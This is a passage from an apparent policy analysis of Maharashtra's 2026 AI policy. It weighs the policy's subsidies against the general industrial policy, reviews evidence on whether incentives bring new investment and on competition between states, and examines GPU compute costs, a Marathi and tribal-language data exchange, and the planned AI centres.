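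If the state pays only after the investment, the subsidy does not help a company raise the money. A company investing Rs 50 crore would still have to find all of it and might wait a year or more for its Rs 10 crore subsidy. Large companies can borrow against an expected payment, but many start-ups cannot, which is one reason their grants would be more useful if the state paid them in advance or in stages.

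Companies also need to know the date from which spending qualifies for subsidies. A firm that bought servers in July, after the cabinet's decision but before the committees existed, might or might not be able to claim. If the government issued a formal order on 6 May, the date in Free Press Journal's report, the order may cover only spending after that date.

For now, a company would be unwise to count on the full 20 per cent. The Supreme Court's 1979 ruling on broken promises helps companies that relied on a definite offer, and "up to 20 per cent" is not very definite. A written approval from the Executive Committee stating the amount would be much safer to rely on.

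The state had probably not paid any company under the policy by early December. The committee that approves incentives was just over five weeks old, and a company would normally have to apply, get approval and spend its own money before claiming. Prahaar reported Rs 24 crore for centres of excellence, but that is not a subsidy claimed by a company.

### How the incentives fit with the general industrial policy

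AI companies may also be able to claim subsidies under the Maharashtra Industries, Investment and Services Policy, which covers manufacturers and service companies. The state issued it on 31 December 2025, and it runs for five years. ICAI's handbook describes the policy's terms for MSMEs but often relies on what it calls "reported summaries", so the details are worth checking against the official order.

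The general policy defines MSMEs broadly, to include any company with up to Rs 125 crore of plant, machinery or equipment, so the company in the Rs 50 crore example would count as a medium enterprise. The table compares what the two policies offer a firm of that size.

| | AI Policy, as reported | General policy, for MSMEs |
|---|---|---|
| Capital subsidy | Up to 20 per cent of fixed capital | Up to 20 per cent, with a limit of Rs 25 crore, in selected "thrust" sectors |
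| Stamp duty | Full exemption | Full exemption in less developed areas, half in the most developed |
| Electricity price | Rs 2 off per unit for ten years | Re 1 off per unit for three years, with a limit of Rs 1 crore, in the least developed areas |
| Local hiring | No condition reported | 80 per cent of direct employees |

The AI Policy is more generous in every category, most of all for electricity. Under the general policy, the example company would reach the Rs 1 crore limit with its first year's electricity use, assuming the limit covers all three years, whereas it could receive Rs 20 crore under the AI Policy.

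But the general policy has benefits that the AI announcement lacks, and some suit software companies better. Eligible service companies can get back up to half their rent over five years, although only the first 20 in each district qualify. They can also get back half of their employer contributions to the Employees' Provident Fund, subject to salary limits.

A company can also get a refund of the state's share of the goods and services tax (GST) on its first sale of eligible products within Maharashtra, but not on exports. The state's share is 9 per cent for most software and IT services. A company selling Rs 20 crore of services a year to customers in the state could get back Rs 1.8 crore a year if those services were eligible, nearly as much as the electricity incentive in the Rs 50 crore example.

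It is not clear whether a company can use both policies at once. ICAI notes that policies for particular sectors may operate alongside the general one, and advises companies to work out which benefits suit them. The rules might make a company choose one policy, let it claim different benefits from each, or let it claim twice for the same spending. Governments usually forbid double claims. These would be hard to defend, since two capital subsidies of 20 per cent would have taxpayers covering 40 per cent of a company's fixed investment. The rules will also have to account for the state's 2023 IT policy, which many AI companies would seem to fit.

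The general policy also caps the total support a company can receive, with higher caps in poorer areas. ICAI gives the caps for manufacturing MSMEs, and the third column shows what they come to for a project of Rs 50 crore.

| Area | Ceiling, per cent of fixed capital | Ceiling on a Rs 50 crore project, Rs crore | Period, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (most developed) | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Group B | 40 | 20 | 7 |
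| Group C | 50 | 25 | 7 |
| Group D | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Group D+ | 70 | 35 | 10 |
| Vidarbha, Marathwada and four other districts | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Districts without industry, areas affected by Maoist insurgency and "aspirational" districts | 100 | 50 | 10 |

The AI Policy's capital and electricity subsidies alone could give the example company Rs 30 crore over ten years. That equals the general policy's ceiling in Group D and is twice its ceiling in Group A, which includes developed parts of Pune district. If officials also applied the general ceilings to AI companies, a company in Pune could lose half of what the April announcement seemed to offer.

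They would have a good reason to do so. The general policy pays more in poorer areas to draw industry away from the cities that already have most of it, while the AI incentives, as reported, are the same everywhere. AI companies would mostly choose Mumbai or Pune anyway, because the engineers and customers are there. Unless the AI incentives vary by area, much of the money is likely to go to the two cities that the general policy treats as needing it least.

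## Whether subsidies bring new investment, and the competition between states

Some of the companies that claim Maharashtra's incentives would have invested in the state anyway. Additionality is the share of subsidised investment that would not have happened without the subsidy. The lower it is, the more the state spends for each project it gains. If the state pays Rs 10 crore to each of ten identical projects and eight would have come anyway, it spends Rs 100 crore to gain two projects, or Rs 50 crore each.

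The table applies the same arithmetic to the capital subsidy of up to 20 per cent. In every row, companies invest the targeted Rs 10,000 crore and the state pays the full Rs 2,000 crore.

| Additional share, per cent | Investment gained, Rs crore | Subsidy per Rs 100 gained, Rs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 40 |
| 25 | 2,500 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 1,000 |

If the additional share is below 20 per cent, the state pays out more than the investment it gains. That could still be worthwhile, but only if the extra projects produced a lot of wages and tax. In every row, the government could truthfully say it had met its target.

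Tata committed to its campus near Navi Mumbai before Maharashtra's AI policy existed, so the policy almost certainly did not persuade it. Most cases are harder to judge, because only the company knows whether it would have invested without the subsidy, and a company that wants a subsidy has an incentive to say it would otherwise go elsewhere.

### How often an incentive changes the decision

The best-known estimate comes from the United States. In *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, Bartik (2018) reviewed 34 estimates, from 30 studies, of how many companies would not have chosen a location without the incentive. He concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of 2 to 25 per cent of the companies that receive them. He warned that many of the studies tend to overestimate the effect.

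If the same range applied to Maharashtra's target of 150,000 jobs, and all of them were at subsidised companies, between 3,000 and 37,500 would be additional. But Maharashtra is offering more than a typical American state. *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025), a review by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, puts Virginia's average grant at $41 for every $1,000 of company spending, or about 4 per cent. An incentive five times as large should change more decisions, although the state would also pay more for each decision it changed.

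Virginia's economic development agency objects to the way JLARC uses Bartik's range. In a letter printed with the review, it calls the range a broad generalisation and argues that the effect depends on the project and on the size and design of the incentive. The agency runs many of the programmes, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that the effect varies a lot around the average.

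JLARC also found that, of the completed projects with their own targets, 63 per cent met their investment target but only 28 per cent met their jobs target. Maharashtra will probably see a similar gap, since its incentives favour capital spending over hiring.

### Evidence from India's tax holidays

In 2003 the national government exempted new factories in Himachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand, two Himalayan states, from excise duty for ten years and from income tax for five. It also offered to pay 15 per cent of the cost of plant and machinery, up to Rs 30 lakh. Chaurey's *Do location-based incentives promote industrialisation?* compares industry in the two states before and after the change with industry in neighbouring states, and then with industry in all major states.

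Relative to the comparison states, the incentives raised factory employment by 37 per cent, the number of factories by 27 per cent and fixed capital by 72 per cent. Wages also rose, but housing rents did not.

Chaurey then checked whether the two states had simply taken factories from their neighbours. Closures were no more common in the neighbouring states, and places close to the border did no worse than places further away. The results also held after excluding companies with several plants, which could have shifted production between them. Chaurey roughly estimated that the benefits exceeded the costs by Rs 1,600 crore to Rs 3,000 crore. However, the data end in 2007-08, years before the excise exemption expired, so they don't show whether the factories stayed afterwards.

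Li and Roy's World Bank paper, *The Employment Effect of Place-Based Policies*, supports part of this. They studied the border between Uttarakhand and Uttar Pradesh, which were one state until 2000. Employment rose more on the Uttarakhand side, especially in industries exempt from excise duty. Growth in the number of firms just across the border in Uttar Pradesh stayed stable, so Li and Roy concluded that relocation does not fully explain the gain.

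An earlier and larger programme had a worse outcome. In 1994 the national government scored 360 districts on eight measures of development. New factories in districts that scored below 500 paid no tax on profits for five years and reduced tax for several years after that. *Place-based Preferential Tax Policy and its Spatial Effects* (Hasan, Jiang and Rafols, 2018) compared districts just below the cutoff with districts just above it. The two groups had been very similar before the programme, so a later difference between them was probably due to the tax holiday.

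By 1998 the districts just below the cutoff had 46 per cent more firms in the eligible industries and 45 per cent more jobs. Makers of light goods, such as food and textiles, gained far more than heavy industry. The poorest districts, with scores well below 500, gained almost nothing. Hasan and colleagues suggest that a tax break could not make up for poor infrastructure and a lack of skilled workers.

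The neighbours of the successful districts lost firms. Districts that narrowly missed the tax holiday had 22 per cent fewer firms if they bordered a successful district, and weaker districts that did have the tax holiday lost even more. Hasan and colleagues estimate that the programme added about 812,000 jobs in the successful districts and destroyed over 1.2 million in neighbouring ones, a net loss of about 420,000.

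Most of the losses were in industries that could not claim the tax break, including services. When a factory moved across the district line, local businesses that had depended on it lost customers, and many closed.

That net loss comes from a draft and is best treated as a rough figure. The published version, *Place-based preferential tax policy and industrial development* (Hasan, Jiang and Rafols, 2021), concludes more mildly in its abstract that displacement from neighbouring districts "partly" drove the gains. It also finds that the effects did not last after the programme ended, which is just as important for Maharashtra.

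Hasan and colleagues found that districts lost firms only to places of roughly similar economic strength, which may explain why one programme took so much from its neighbours and the other apparently so little. Himachal Pradesh borders Punjab, which was far more developed and so unlikely to lose many firms to it. The explanation fits Uttarakhand less well, because the land on both sides of its border had recently belonged to one state. If this explanation is right, Maharashtra's incentives are likely to move projects between states, because Hyderabad, Bengaluru and Chennai are close rivals of Mumbai and Pune.

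### From factories to software firms and data centres

Both Indian programmes relied on waiving national taxes, which Maharashtra cannot do. They also targeted factories, which could hire and train local people. This matters because Chaurey found almost no permanent migration into the two Himalayan states even as jobs there multiplied.

A software company needs engineers from the start and usually goes where they already live. A subsidy on its laptops is unlikely to move it to a poor rural district such as Gadchiroli, and it would probably have opened in Pune without one. Additionality is therefore likely to be low, perhaps near the bottom of Bartik's range, for the firms that would have to provide most of the jobs.

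Data centres respond more to incentives, at least in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them. JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) concluded that the state's sales tax exemption had a "sizable influence" on where companies built. This is plausible because a data centre's owner spends a lot on taxable equipment and can compare states by cost.

Some data centres can be built in a wider range of places than others. According to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, the industry clusters where it can get land, power and fibre-optic cable, and often near its customers, because some work, such as financial transactions, cannot tolerate delay. Training a large AI model can, so data centres for training can be much further away. A data centre for Mumbai's banks would probably be built near Mumbai with or without a subsidy, but one for training models could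 be built in Hyderabad or in Visakhapatnam, on the Andhra Pradesh coast.

Maharashtra was also far ahead of other states in data-centre capacity before it had any AI incentives. Telangana Today (2026) reported in November that the state has 55 per cent of India's live capacity and the largest pipeline of projects approved for construction. Earlier state incentives may have helped to build that lead, but a state with more than half the country's capacity has less reason than its rivals to pay companies to come.

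Virginia's exemption also shows how quickly an incentive for data centres can grow. Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026), an opinion column, recounts that legislators first offered it in 2008 for a single county competing for an Apple data centre. The exemption now costs the state $1.9 billion a year. The column cites a JLARC estimate that the state gets back 48 cents in other tax revenue for each dollar it gives up.

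Whether that is a good deal depends on whether the exemption brought the data centres to Virginia. If they would have come anyway, the state would have collected the 48 cents without giving up the dollar. Cardinal News notes that the only sure test is to end the exemption and see which companies leave, which few legislators would risk.

Maharashtra could run a safer, inexpensive test by offering higher AI incentives in some districts than in others with similar economies. Researchers could later compare the two groups, much as they did with the 1994 tax holiday. The Executive Committee could also, at little cost, refuse to pay for anything a company bought or ordered before applying, since the subsidy cannot have caused that spending.

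### What rival states offer

The most useful recent comparison is an index from S&P Global, a financial data company. It covers 19 policies that 11 states have introduced since 2016 for data centres, IT companies and multinationals' technology offices. Free Press Journal's *Telangana Leads India's Data Centre Policy Rankings* (2026) gives the results for Maharashtra and its four main southern rivals.

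| State | Score out of 100 | What S&P Global singled out |
|---|---|---|
| Telangana | About 50 | Electricity and regulatory incentives; the most attractive package overall |
| Maharashtra | About 50 | Balanced support for power, infrastructure, capital and regulation |
| Andhra Pradesh | 42 to 45 | The best land and capital benefits of the 11 states |
| Karnataka | 42 to 45 | Business conditions, including protection under an essential services law |
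| Tamil Nadu | 30 to 40 | Support for capital spending, including renewable energy, but weak electricity incentives |

The index measures how attractive the policies are on paper, not what companies have received, and a high score does not guarantee investment. Andhra Pradesh is in the second group, yet its IT minister, Nara Lokesh, says the state has a surplus of investors in Business Today's *Andhra Pradesh has more data centre demand than it can handle* (2026). If he is right, the state's problem is serving the projects it has, which a bigger subsidy would not solve.

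The index covers the infrastructure and IT packages that states already had, and Free Press Journal does not list AI policies among the types the index includes. Maharashtra was therefore level with the leading states even without the incentives it announced in April. Those incentives will matter most to companies for which the existing package was almost good enough, and there may be few of them.

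*Why Aren't the Data Centres Paying Us?* (Chavaly, 2026) lists incentives offered around the country, including land at a discount of 25 to 50 per cent and an electricity subsidy of Re 1 a unit for 20 years. Maharashtra's subsidy of Rs 2 a unit for ten years adds up to the same amount for a company with steady consumption, but it is worth more because the company receives the money sooner. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, Maharashtra's subsidy is worth about Rs 13.4 today for each unit the company uses per year, compared with about Rs 9.8 for the 20-year subsidy.

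Chavaly, who used to work in the national finance ministry, argues that states get little in return for subsidies. She cites official documents for a Google and Adani data-centre project in Visakhapatnam that show 2,415 jobs, including 1,725 permanent ones once it is running. She adds that these numbers are contested, because industry data suggest a very large data centre may need only 30 to 60 permanent staff on site.

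### The case against bidding for the same projects

Even if a subsidy brings a project to Maharashtra that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, India gains nothing if "elsewhere" was Telangana. The project is additional for one state and not for the country. Critics of competition between states build their case on this difference, and it rests on four premises:

1. Companies decide to invest in India for reasons that individual states do not control.
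2. More than one state can meet a typical project's needs.
3. Each of those states would rather win the project with a subsidy than lose it, so all of them offer one.
4. Similar offers cancel out, and the project goes where it would have gone without them.

If states use subsidies to compete for a project that would be built anyway, total investment stays the same and taxpayers hand money to companies. Suppose a data centre is worth Rs 100 crore in tax and wages to either of two equally suitable states. Without subsidies, each has an even chance of getting it. If one state offers Rs 20 crore, it wins and gains Rs 80 crore after the subsidy, so the other has reason to offer Rs 30 crore. The bidding can continue until the subsidy is close to Rs 100 crore and the winner gains almost nothing. Both states would do better if they agreed not to bid, but each would be tempted to break the agreement.

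The first premise has good support for data centres. Building one costs $6 million to $7 million per megawatt in India and $10 million to $14 million in the United States, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India's data-centre allure costs at least a third lower*. Foreign cloud providers also have a national tax holiday until 2047, whichever state they choose, as ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026) reports. Still, some companies must be choosing between India and other countries, such as Malaysia, and a state subsidy could lead them to choose India. For factories, Chaurey's results are evidence against the premise, since most of the growth in the two Himalayan states did not seem to come from their neighbours.

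The second premise is true of AI training but much less true of services that must be close to Mumbai. The third matches how states behave. In October 2025 Karnataka's IT minister, Priyank Kharge, complained that Andhra Pradesh had offered Google incentives worth Rs 22,000 crore. Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026) notes that India has no binding national framework for data centres and that the states have led on policy, so no national rule for the industry limits what they can offer. States in the US have competed in the same way, and spending on business incentives there tripled between 1990 and 2015, according to the Virginia agency's letter.

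The fourth premise is the weakest, because the offers differ. A poorer state that bids more may win a project that would otherwise have gone to a rich one, and a job may do more good in the poorer state. This is a reasonable defence of subsidies in Uttarakhand or in Maharashtra's poorer districts, but not in Mumbai and Pune. If Maharashtra outbids poorer states, it takes jobs away from places where they may do more good.

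### Learning, clusters and faster approvals

Defenders of competition also argue that states learn from each other. NITI Aayog's *Investment Friendliness Index* (2026), from the national government's policy think tank, is meant to help states find gaps in their policies and copy what works elsewhere through "healthy competition". If several states try different incentives, India should find out sooner which ones waste money. But that requires states to publish what they paid and what they got in return, and a state that outbid its neighbour has little reason to reveal that it overpaid.

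Another reply is that a temporary subsidy could start a cluster of technology companies that benefits the whole country long after the subsidy ends. When many such companies are in one place, engineers can change jobs without moving house and specialised suppliers find enough customers, which makes each company more productive.

Such subsidies have a poor record, however. Virginia gave large grants to two semiconductor manufacturers in the hope that an industry would grow around them, but JLARC found that it did not. The gains from India's 1994 tax holiday also faded. India's AI companies already have clusters, and according to S&P Global, Maharashtra, Telangana and Karnataka have about 70 per cent of the country's operating data-centre capacity. A subsidy that draws a company from Bengaluru to Pune strengthens Pune's cluster but weakens Bengaluru's.

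The reply about administration is more convincing. States also compete by approving projects faster and supplying power more reliably. S&P Global Energy said in the Free Press Journal that rivalry is encouraging both, along with better-targeted incentives. These improvements lower the real cost of doing business and help companies that never asked for a subsidy.

How a state government responds to incentives may matter more than the incentives themselves. Himachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand received the same national incentive package in 2003, but their economies grew differently afterwards. *The Great Convergence*, a study from the prime minister's economic advisers, attributes the difference to how each state government responded.

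Maharashtra has plenty of room to compete by improving conditions for business, since its investors complain about land and the price of power. If it halves the time a company waits for an electricity connection, the company gains even if Telangana does the same.

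## Computing power, data, AI cities and training

Besides paying subsidies, Maharashtra plans to provide companies and departments with computing power, data and training. The cabinet promised at least 2,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models, through Compute-as-a-Service. Users share these machines over the internet instead of buying their own.

### How Compute-as-a-Service works

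In a typical service, an operator keeps the GPUs in a data centre, usually eight to a server. A user applies with a description of the project and an estimate of the GPU hours it needs (a GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour). Someone checks the application and allots time. The user logs in, uploads data and submits a job, which waits in a queue until enough GPUs are free. The operator records the hours and either charges for them or deducts them from the user's allowance.

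In its statement, as reported, the cabinet did not explain who will own Maharashtra's machines or how the state will allocate and price time on them. The list of users has also changed. In April, The Hitavada reported that the platform would serve all government departments, and Mhamunkar added "institutions". A month later, Fadnavis said the 2,000 GPUs were for start-ups, innovators and researchers, according to News On AIR.

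If the state intends to serve all of them, it would need a rule for who goes first when the health department and a start-up want the same machines. It would also have to keep confidential government data separate from other users' work.

The IndiaAI Mission is one of two existing systems that show how Maharashtra might run its own. Private companies own the GPUs and bid to supply them at an hourly price, and the lowest bid for each type of chip sets the rate. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that 14 companies have won places, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. After three rounds, the average rate was nearly Rs 115 per GPU hour, and Nvidia's H100, a high-end chip, cost around Rs 140 (about $1.50). Start-ups, researchers and universities apply to the mission for time, which the national government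 subsidises.

In Gujarat, Maharashtra's northern neighbour, the state-owned company Gujarat Informatics Limited manages a central pool of GPUs for departments, public bodies and selected start-ups, according to Prokerala's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026). It allots GPU time according to whether a project is technically feasible, whether its purpose has approval, how urgent it is and how much capacity is free. Gujarat announced in September that this system was operating. Press coverage up to early December gives no operator, site or hourly price for Maharashtra's system.

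The choice of model affects the cost less than one might expect. Running continuously, 2,000 GPUs provide about 17.5 million GPU hours a year. At the national H100 rate, the state would pay suppliers about Rs 245 crore (about $26 million) a year, or about Rs 1,230 crore over five years. One year's bill would be about 86% of the Rs 285 crore of state money announced so far for everything else.

Buying could cost about as much. Yotta plans to install 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi for $7.5 billion, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*. That is about $79,000 per GPU, so 2,000 at that price would cost about Rs 1,470 crore. Yotta is probably buying newer, faster chips than the H100, and the $7.5 billion may include buildings and power equipment.

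The larger risk in either case is that the GPUs sit idle. A senior national official told Business Standard that there is "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The national government has therefore agreed to let suppliers sell GPU time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. In its latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it will also buy five years of GPU time from the winners in advance and allocate it as people apply. This protects the suppliers, but taxpayers will pay for any hours that nobody uses. If Maharashtra also bought time in advance, at Rs 140 an hour, and the GPUs were busy only 30 per cent of the time, each hour used would cost about Rs 467.

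Maharashtra could avoid most of this risk by paying for its start-ups and universities to use the national pool. A pool of its own makes more sense for government departments, which may not want to put police or hospital records on a shared national system and may need guaranteed computing time during a flood or an epidemic. But departments alone are unlikely to need 2,000 GPUs for some years. It would be cheaper to start with a few hundred and add more as demand grows.

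### What 2,000 GPUs can do

The first national bidding round secured 18,693 GPUs, and by late 2025 the national government put the pool at more than 38,000. Maharashtra's 2,000 would increase that pool by about 5 per cent. The draft *Goa Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2026* (Government of Goa, 2026) plans only 100.

The clusters that train the world's strongest models are far larger. By mid-2025, the American company xAI had about 200,000 GPUs at its Colossus site in Memphis, a hundred times the number Maharashtra plans, and the largest clusters have grown since then. Yotta's planned Delhi installation would have nearly 50 times as many GPUs as Maharashtra plans.

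The capacity of 2,000 GPUs depends on the chip, which the state has not specified. H100s are a reasonable assumption because they made up 12,896 of the GPUs in the first national round. Meta published the number of H100 hours it used to train each of its three Llama 3.1 models in 2024. The table shows how long the same work would take on 2,000 H100s and what it would cost at Rs 140 an hour. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and more of them usually make it more capable.

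| Model | H100 hours, million | Time on 2,000 H100s | Cost, Rs crore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.46 | 1 month | 20 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.0 | 5 months | 98 |
| 405 billion parameters | 30.84 | 21 months | 432 |

Maharashtra could therefore train a small language model from scratch in a month if nobody else used the machines, but it could not train a leading one. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 13 times as much computation as the largest model in the table. That much computation would take more than 20 years on 2,000 H100s.

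Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, is much cheaper. Suppose a university wants to adapt a free 70-billion-parameter model to Marathi legal documents, and has 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) of text, or about 1,000 books. One server with eight H100s could process all of it in roughly five hours, using a method that adjusts only a small part of the model. The computing would cost under Rs 10,000, and 250 teams could do such work at the same time. Collecting and checking the documents would cost far more.

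The GPUs could also answer about 108 million questions a day, nearly one for every person counted in Maharashtra at the 2011 census. This cautiously assumes that each of the 250 eight-GPU servers, running the same model, produces 2,500 tokens a second, enough for five 500-token answers. In practice, people would ask most of their questions during the day, and a public chatbot would need only a small part of the pool.

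### The State AI Data Exchange

Under the second pillar, data, Maharashtra plans to create datasets in Marathi, regional dialects and tribal languages and to share them through a State AI Data Exchange. In a release carried in Lokmat Times' *AI policy aims to position Maharashtra at forefront of digital-technology landscape* (2026), the state's minister promises financial support for this work but gives no amount.

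A data exchange is mainly a catalogue of datasets with rules for their use. A department would list and describe a dataset, remove or protect personal details, and choose a licence. Companies and researchers could search the catalogue and download open data immediately. For sensitive data, such as hospital records, the exchange could require approval or let researchers run their programs on the state's own computers without taking a copy. Maharashtra has not announced which forms of access it will offer.

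The planned link to the national AIKosh platform would let developers in other states find Maharashtra's data without knowing about the state's exchange. The Hitavada calls AIKosh the "AI Fund", which is almost certainly a mistranslation, since *kosh* can mean a treasury as well as a collection.

### Why scarce text weakens models

A language model learns grammar, facts and style from examples, and it has few examples in most Indian languages. English makes up over 40 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training data. Marathi makes up well under 0.1 per cent, although the 2011 census counted 83 million native speakers, more than 1 per cent of the world's population at the time.

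With little Marathi text to train on, a model makes more grammatical mistakes and is less accurate about local institutions. It may, for example, translate *satbara* as a number. The word literally means "seven-twelve", after two village forms, but it refers to the record farmers in Maharashtra use to prove what land they hold. Marathi can also take more computing power to process, because developers usually choose tokens to suit the languages that dominate their data. A Marathi sentence therefore often needs more tokens than an English one with the same meaning.

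More Marathi text would help, but the state cannot collect enough to train a good model on Marathi alone. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs at least 20 tokens of training text for each parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters would therefore need at least 160 billion tokens, or about 1.6 million books, and developers now use far more. Developers make up for the shortage by training on many languages at once. Marathi gains a lot from this because it shares a script and much vocabulary with Hindi.

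AI products already handle standard Marathi. The Indus assistant that Maharashtra is buying for its officials works in 22 languages, including Marathi, according to Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work*. The state's money would therefore probably do more good if spent on dialects and tribal languages, which companies have little commercial reason to support.

Reports of the policy don't name the tribal languages. The most widely spoken in Maharashtra include Bhili, Gondi and Korku, none of which is among the 22 languages listed in India's Constitution. Bhili is related to Marathi, but Gondi belongs to the same family as Telugu and Tamil, and Korku to a third family, so training a model on Marathi will help less with Gondi and Korku. People seldom write these languages, and Gondi has several scripts and no standard spelling. Collecting data will therefore mean recording people in villages,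 agreeing on how to write down what they say and paying native speakers to transcribe it, which is slow and expensive.

The most useful first step for the state may be to produce a test with a few thousand questions in each language, written and checked by native speakers. The test would show which existing models work and where they fail. It would be much cheaper than a training dataset, and every department that buys a chatbot could use it.

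### Consent, privacy and quality

Departments already hold large amounts of data, but people gave it to them for other reasons. A patient who gives a public hospital her medical history for treatment has not agreed to let a company use it to train a commercial product. Under the national data protection Act, consent covers a specified purpose, so a department that wants to put personal records on the exchange needs new consent, another legal ground or a way of removing the personal information.

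Removing names is often not enough to make data anonymous. A record of a 43-year-old woman with a rare disease in a village of 600 people identifies her to her neighbours. Speech is even harder to make anonymous, because people can recognise a voice and software can copy it. Volunteers who record Gondi sentences should know that a developer may use their voices to build a system that speaks.

They can also withdraw consent later, but that may not achieve much. Although the exchange can delete a recording from its servers, it cannot easily remove what a finished model has learned from the recording, and developers will rarely retrain a model because one person has withdrawn consent. Explaining the risks before recording anyone is therefore important.

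With tribal languages, an individual's consent may not be enough. A storyteller can agree to a recording of a ritual song that other members of the community think outsiders should not hear. If a company later sells a product built on the recordings, the community may reasonably expect something in return. Maharashtra could deal with both problems by consulting communities first and writing conditions on commercial use into the licence, though some developers will avoid data that comes with such conditions.

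Copyright also limits what the state can share. Modern Marathi novels and newspapers are among the best sources of good prose, but the state doesn't own them and would have to negotiate with publishers.

The quality of the state's own documents will vary. Many older Marathi files use fonts from before the adoption of Unicode, the standard that gives each character a single code, so their text turns into nonsense when someone copies it. Scanning software misreads worn or handwritten pages. Much of the web text in less common languages is poor machine translation, and a model trained on it learns the mistakes. Government circulars are at least genuine Marathi, but a model trained mainly on them would write in official language and handle the everyday speech of rural Vidarbha poorly.

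No dataset will be free of such faults, so the exchange should require a record of each dataset's sources, dates, dialects and checks. Developers could then decide whether it suits their purpose.

### Cities, centres, incubators and a training centre

Four of the policy's plans have similar names but different purposes. The table gives their status in early December 2026, as far as press reports show.

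| Plan | Purpose | Locations named | Public money announced | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five AI Innovation Cities | Bring AI companies and researchers together in one place | None | None | No sites announced |
| Six Centres of Excellence | Develop AI for one sector each | None in April; three possible sites named in December | Rs 24 crore, if those three belong to the policy | Funding reported on 4 December |
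| 12 incubators | Help new companies get started | None | No total, but grants of up to Rs 1 crore per start-up | None announced as open |
| Maharashtra Centre for Advanced AI Training (MCAT) | Teach AI skills | None | None | Not announced as open |

The AI cities are the least clearly defined. They are meant "to promote research and industry collaboration", according to News On AIR's *Maharashtra Government Announces Artificial Intelligence Policy 2026 to Boost Investment and Jobs* (2026). Hindusthan Samachar reported AI cities "in five innovation zones", Mhamunkar wrote of clusters, and Fadnavis spoke in May of "AI Innovation Regions". A region could be a whole district where the state improves power lines and internet cables for existing companies, while a city suggests new construction on empty land, which costs far more and takes much longer.

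Tata's proposed AI Innovation City, near Navi Mumbai's airport, is the only project with a similar name and a known site. Bhagwat reports that it would also have semiconductor work and global capability centres, the offices where multinationals do technology and support work in India. She mentions the AI Innovation Regions separately and doesn't describe Tata's project as one of the five. If the state later counts it, a private company will have built one of the policy's five cities under an earlier agreement.

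The Centres of Excellence will be teams, each working on AI for a single field: agriculture, health, education, cities, the state's finances, or the Marathi language and its culture. A good agriculture centre, for example, would collect photographs of diseased crops, train a model to recognise the disease, test the model with farmers and hand it over to the department that will run it.

Better-funded national centres already cover four of Maharashtra's six subjects. In October 2024 the national government announced three centres, for healthcare, agriculture and sustainable cities, with Rs 990 crore between them (Ministry of Education, *Shri Dharmendra Pradhan announces 3 Centres of Excellence in AI*, 2024). It promised a fourth, for education, in its budget the following February. Maharashtra's work on the other two subjects, Marathi and the state's own finances, is the least likely to repeat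 work done elsewhere.

Incubators support companies and Centres of Excellence develop technology, but a start-up might use both. Lokmat Times also reports an "Applied AI Accelerator", which is meant to increase the use of AI in manufacturing, although the term "accelerator" often refers to a start-up programme.

The training centre, MCAT, is planned as a joint project of industry and universities. That could keep its courses close to what employers want, provided companies contribute teachers and real projects. The reports don't identify the companies or universities that will take part.

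### The new centres and the 2025 agreements

Maharashtra announced AI centres before it had an AI policy. *Maharashtra To Get AI Centres In Mumbai, Pune & Nagpur* (Bhagat, 2025) reports that the state signed an MoU with Microsoft in April 2025 to set up three Centres of Excellence.

Each had a specific task, according to CoinGeek. The first would analyse maps and satellite images for urban planning and disaster management. Pune's would use AI in criminal investigations and forensic work. Nagpur's would do research and training, mainly for the police and for officials who investigate corruption.

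The Bridge Chronicle's *IBM to Establish Three AI Centres in Mumbai, Pune, and Nagpur* describes an agreement with IBM for centres in the same three cities, covering almost the same subjects. Either the state signed nearly identical agreements with two companies or the article names the wrong company. Microsoft's role is better supported, because two other accounts name it and it later helped build MahaCrimeOS AI, the state's system for criminal investigations.

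The Rs 24 crore that Prahaar reported on 4 December is for centres in Navi Mumbai, Pune and Nagpur. The 2025 agreement lists the same cities, except that it has Mumbai instead of Navi Mumbai. The simplest explanation is that the state is now paying for the centres it announced with Microsoft. But the money could also be for the first three of the policy's six centres, since Pune and Nagpur are obvious choices for any state programme.

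Of the three 2025 subjects (mapping, forensics and police training), only mapping clearly fits one of the policy's six sectors, urban development. If the Rs 24 crore is for those three subjects, the centres for health, agriculture, education, Marathi and finance still have no money. The government could clarify this by stating which sector each of the three centres will serve.

Part of Maharashtra's Rs 24 crore may come from a national programme to fund AI centres. The national IT ministry asked states to propose centres so that it could release funds for them, according to Telecom Live's *MeitY seeks proposals for establishing AI centres in states*. ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reports that the ministry had approved 58 across the country by July 2026. Two of them are in Gujarat, according to Free Press Journal's *IndiaAI Mission Gives Gujarat Massive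 AI Boost*.

The state's higher education department also has its own scheme. Mhamunkar, in *Maharashtra Launches ‘CM-SRISTHI’ Scheme*, reports that it will run for five years from 2026-27 and create Centres of Excellence at major institutions for research in AI, quantum computing, semiconductors and robotics. These centres are separate from the six AI Centres of Excellence that the cabinet promised, so a combined count in 2031 may not show whether all six were built.

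The three centres will be small, whatever their purpose. If the Rs 24 crore is divided equally, each will get Rs 8 crore (about $860,000). Kerala is spending Rs 40 crore on two centres with the IndiaAI Mission, according to *Kerala Launches Rs 40 Crore Twin AI Centres* (2026).

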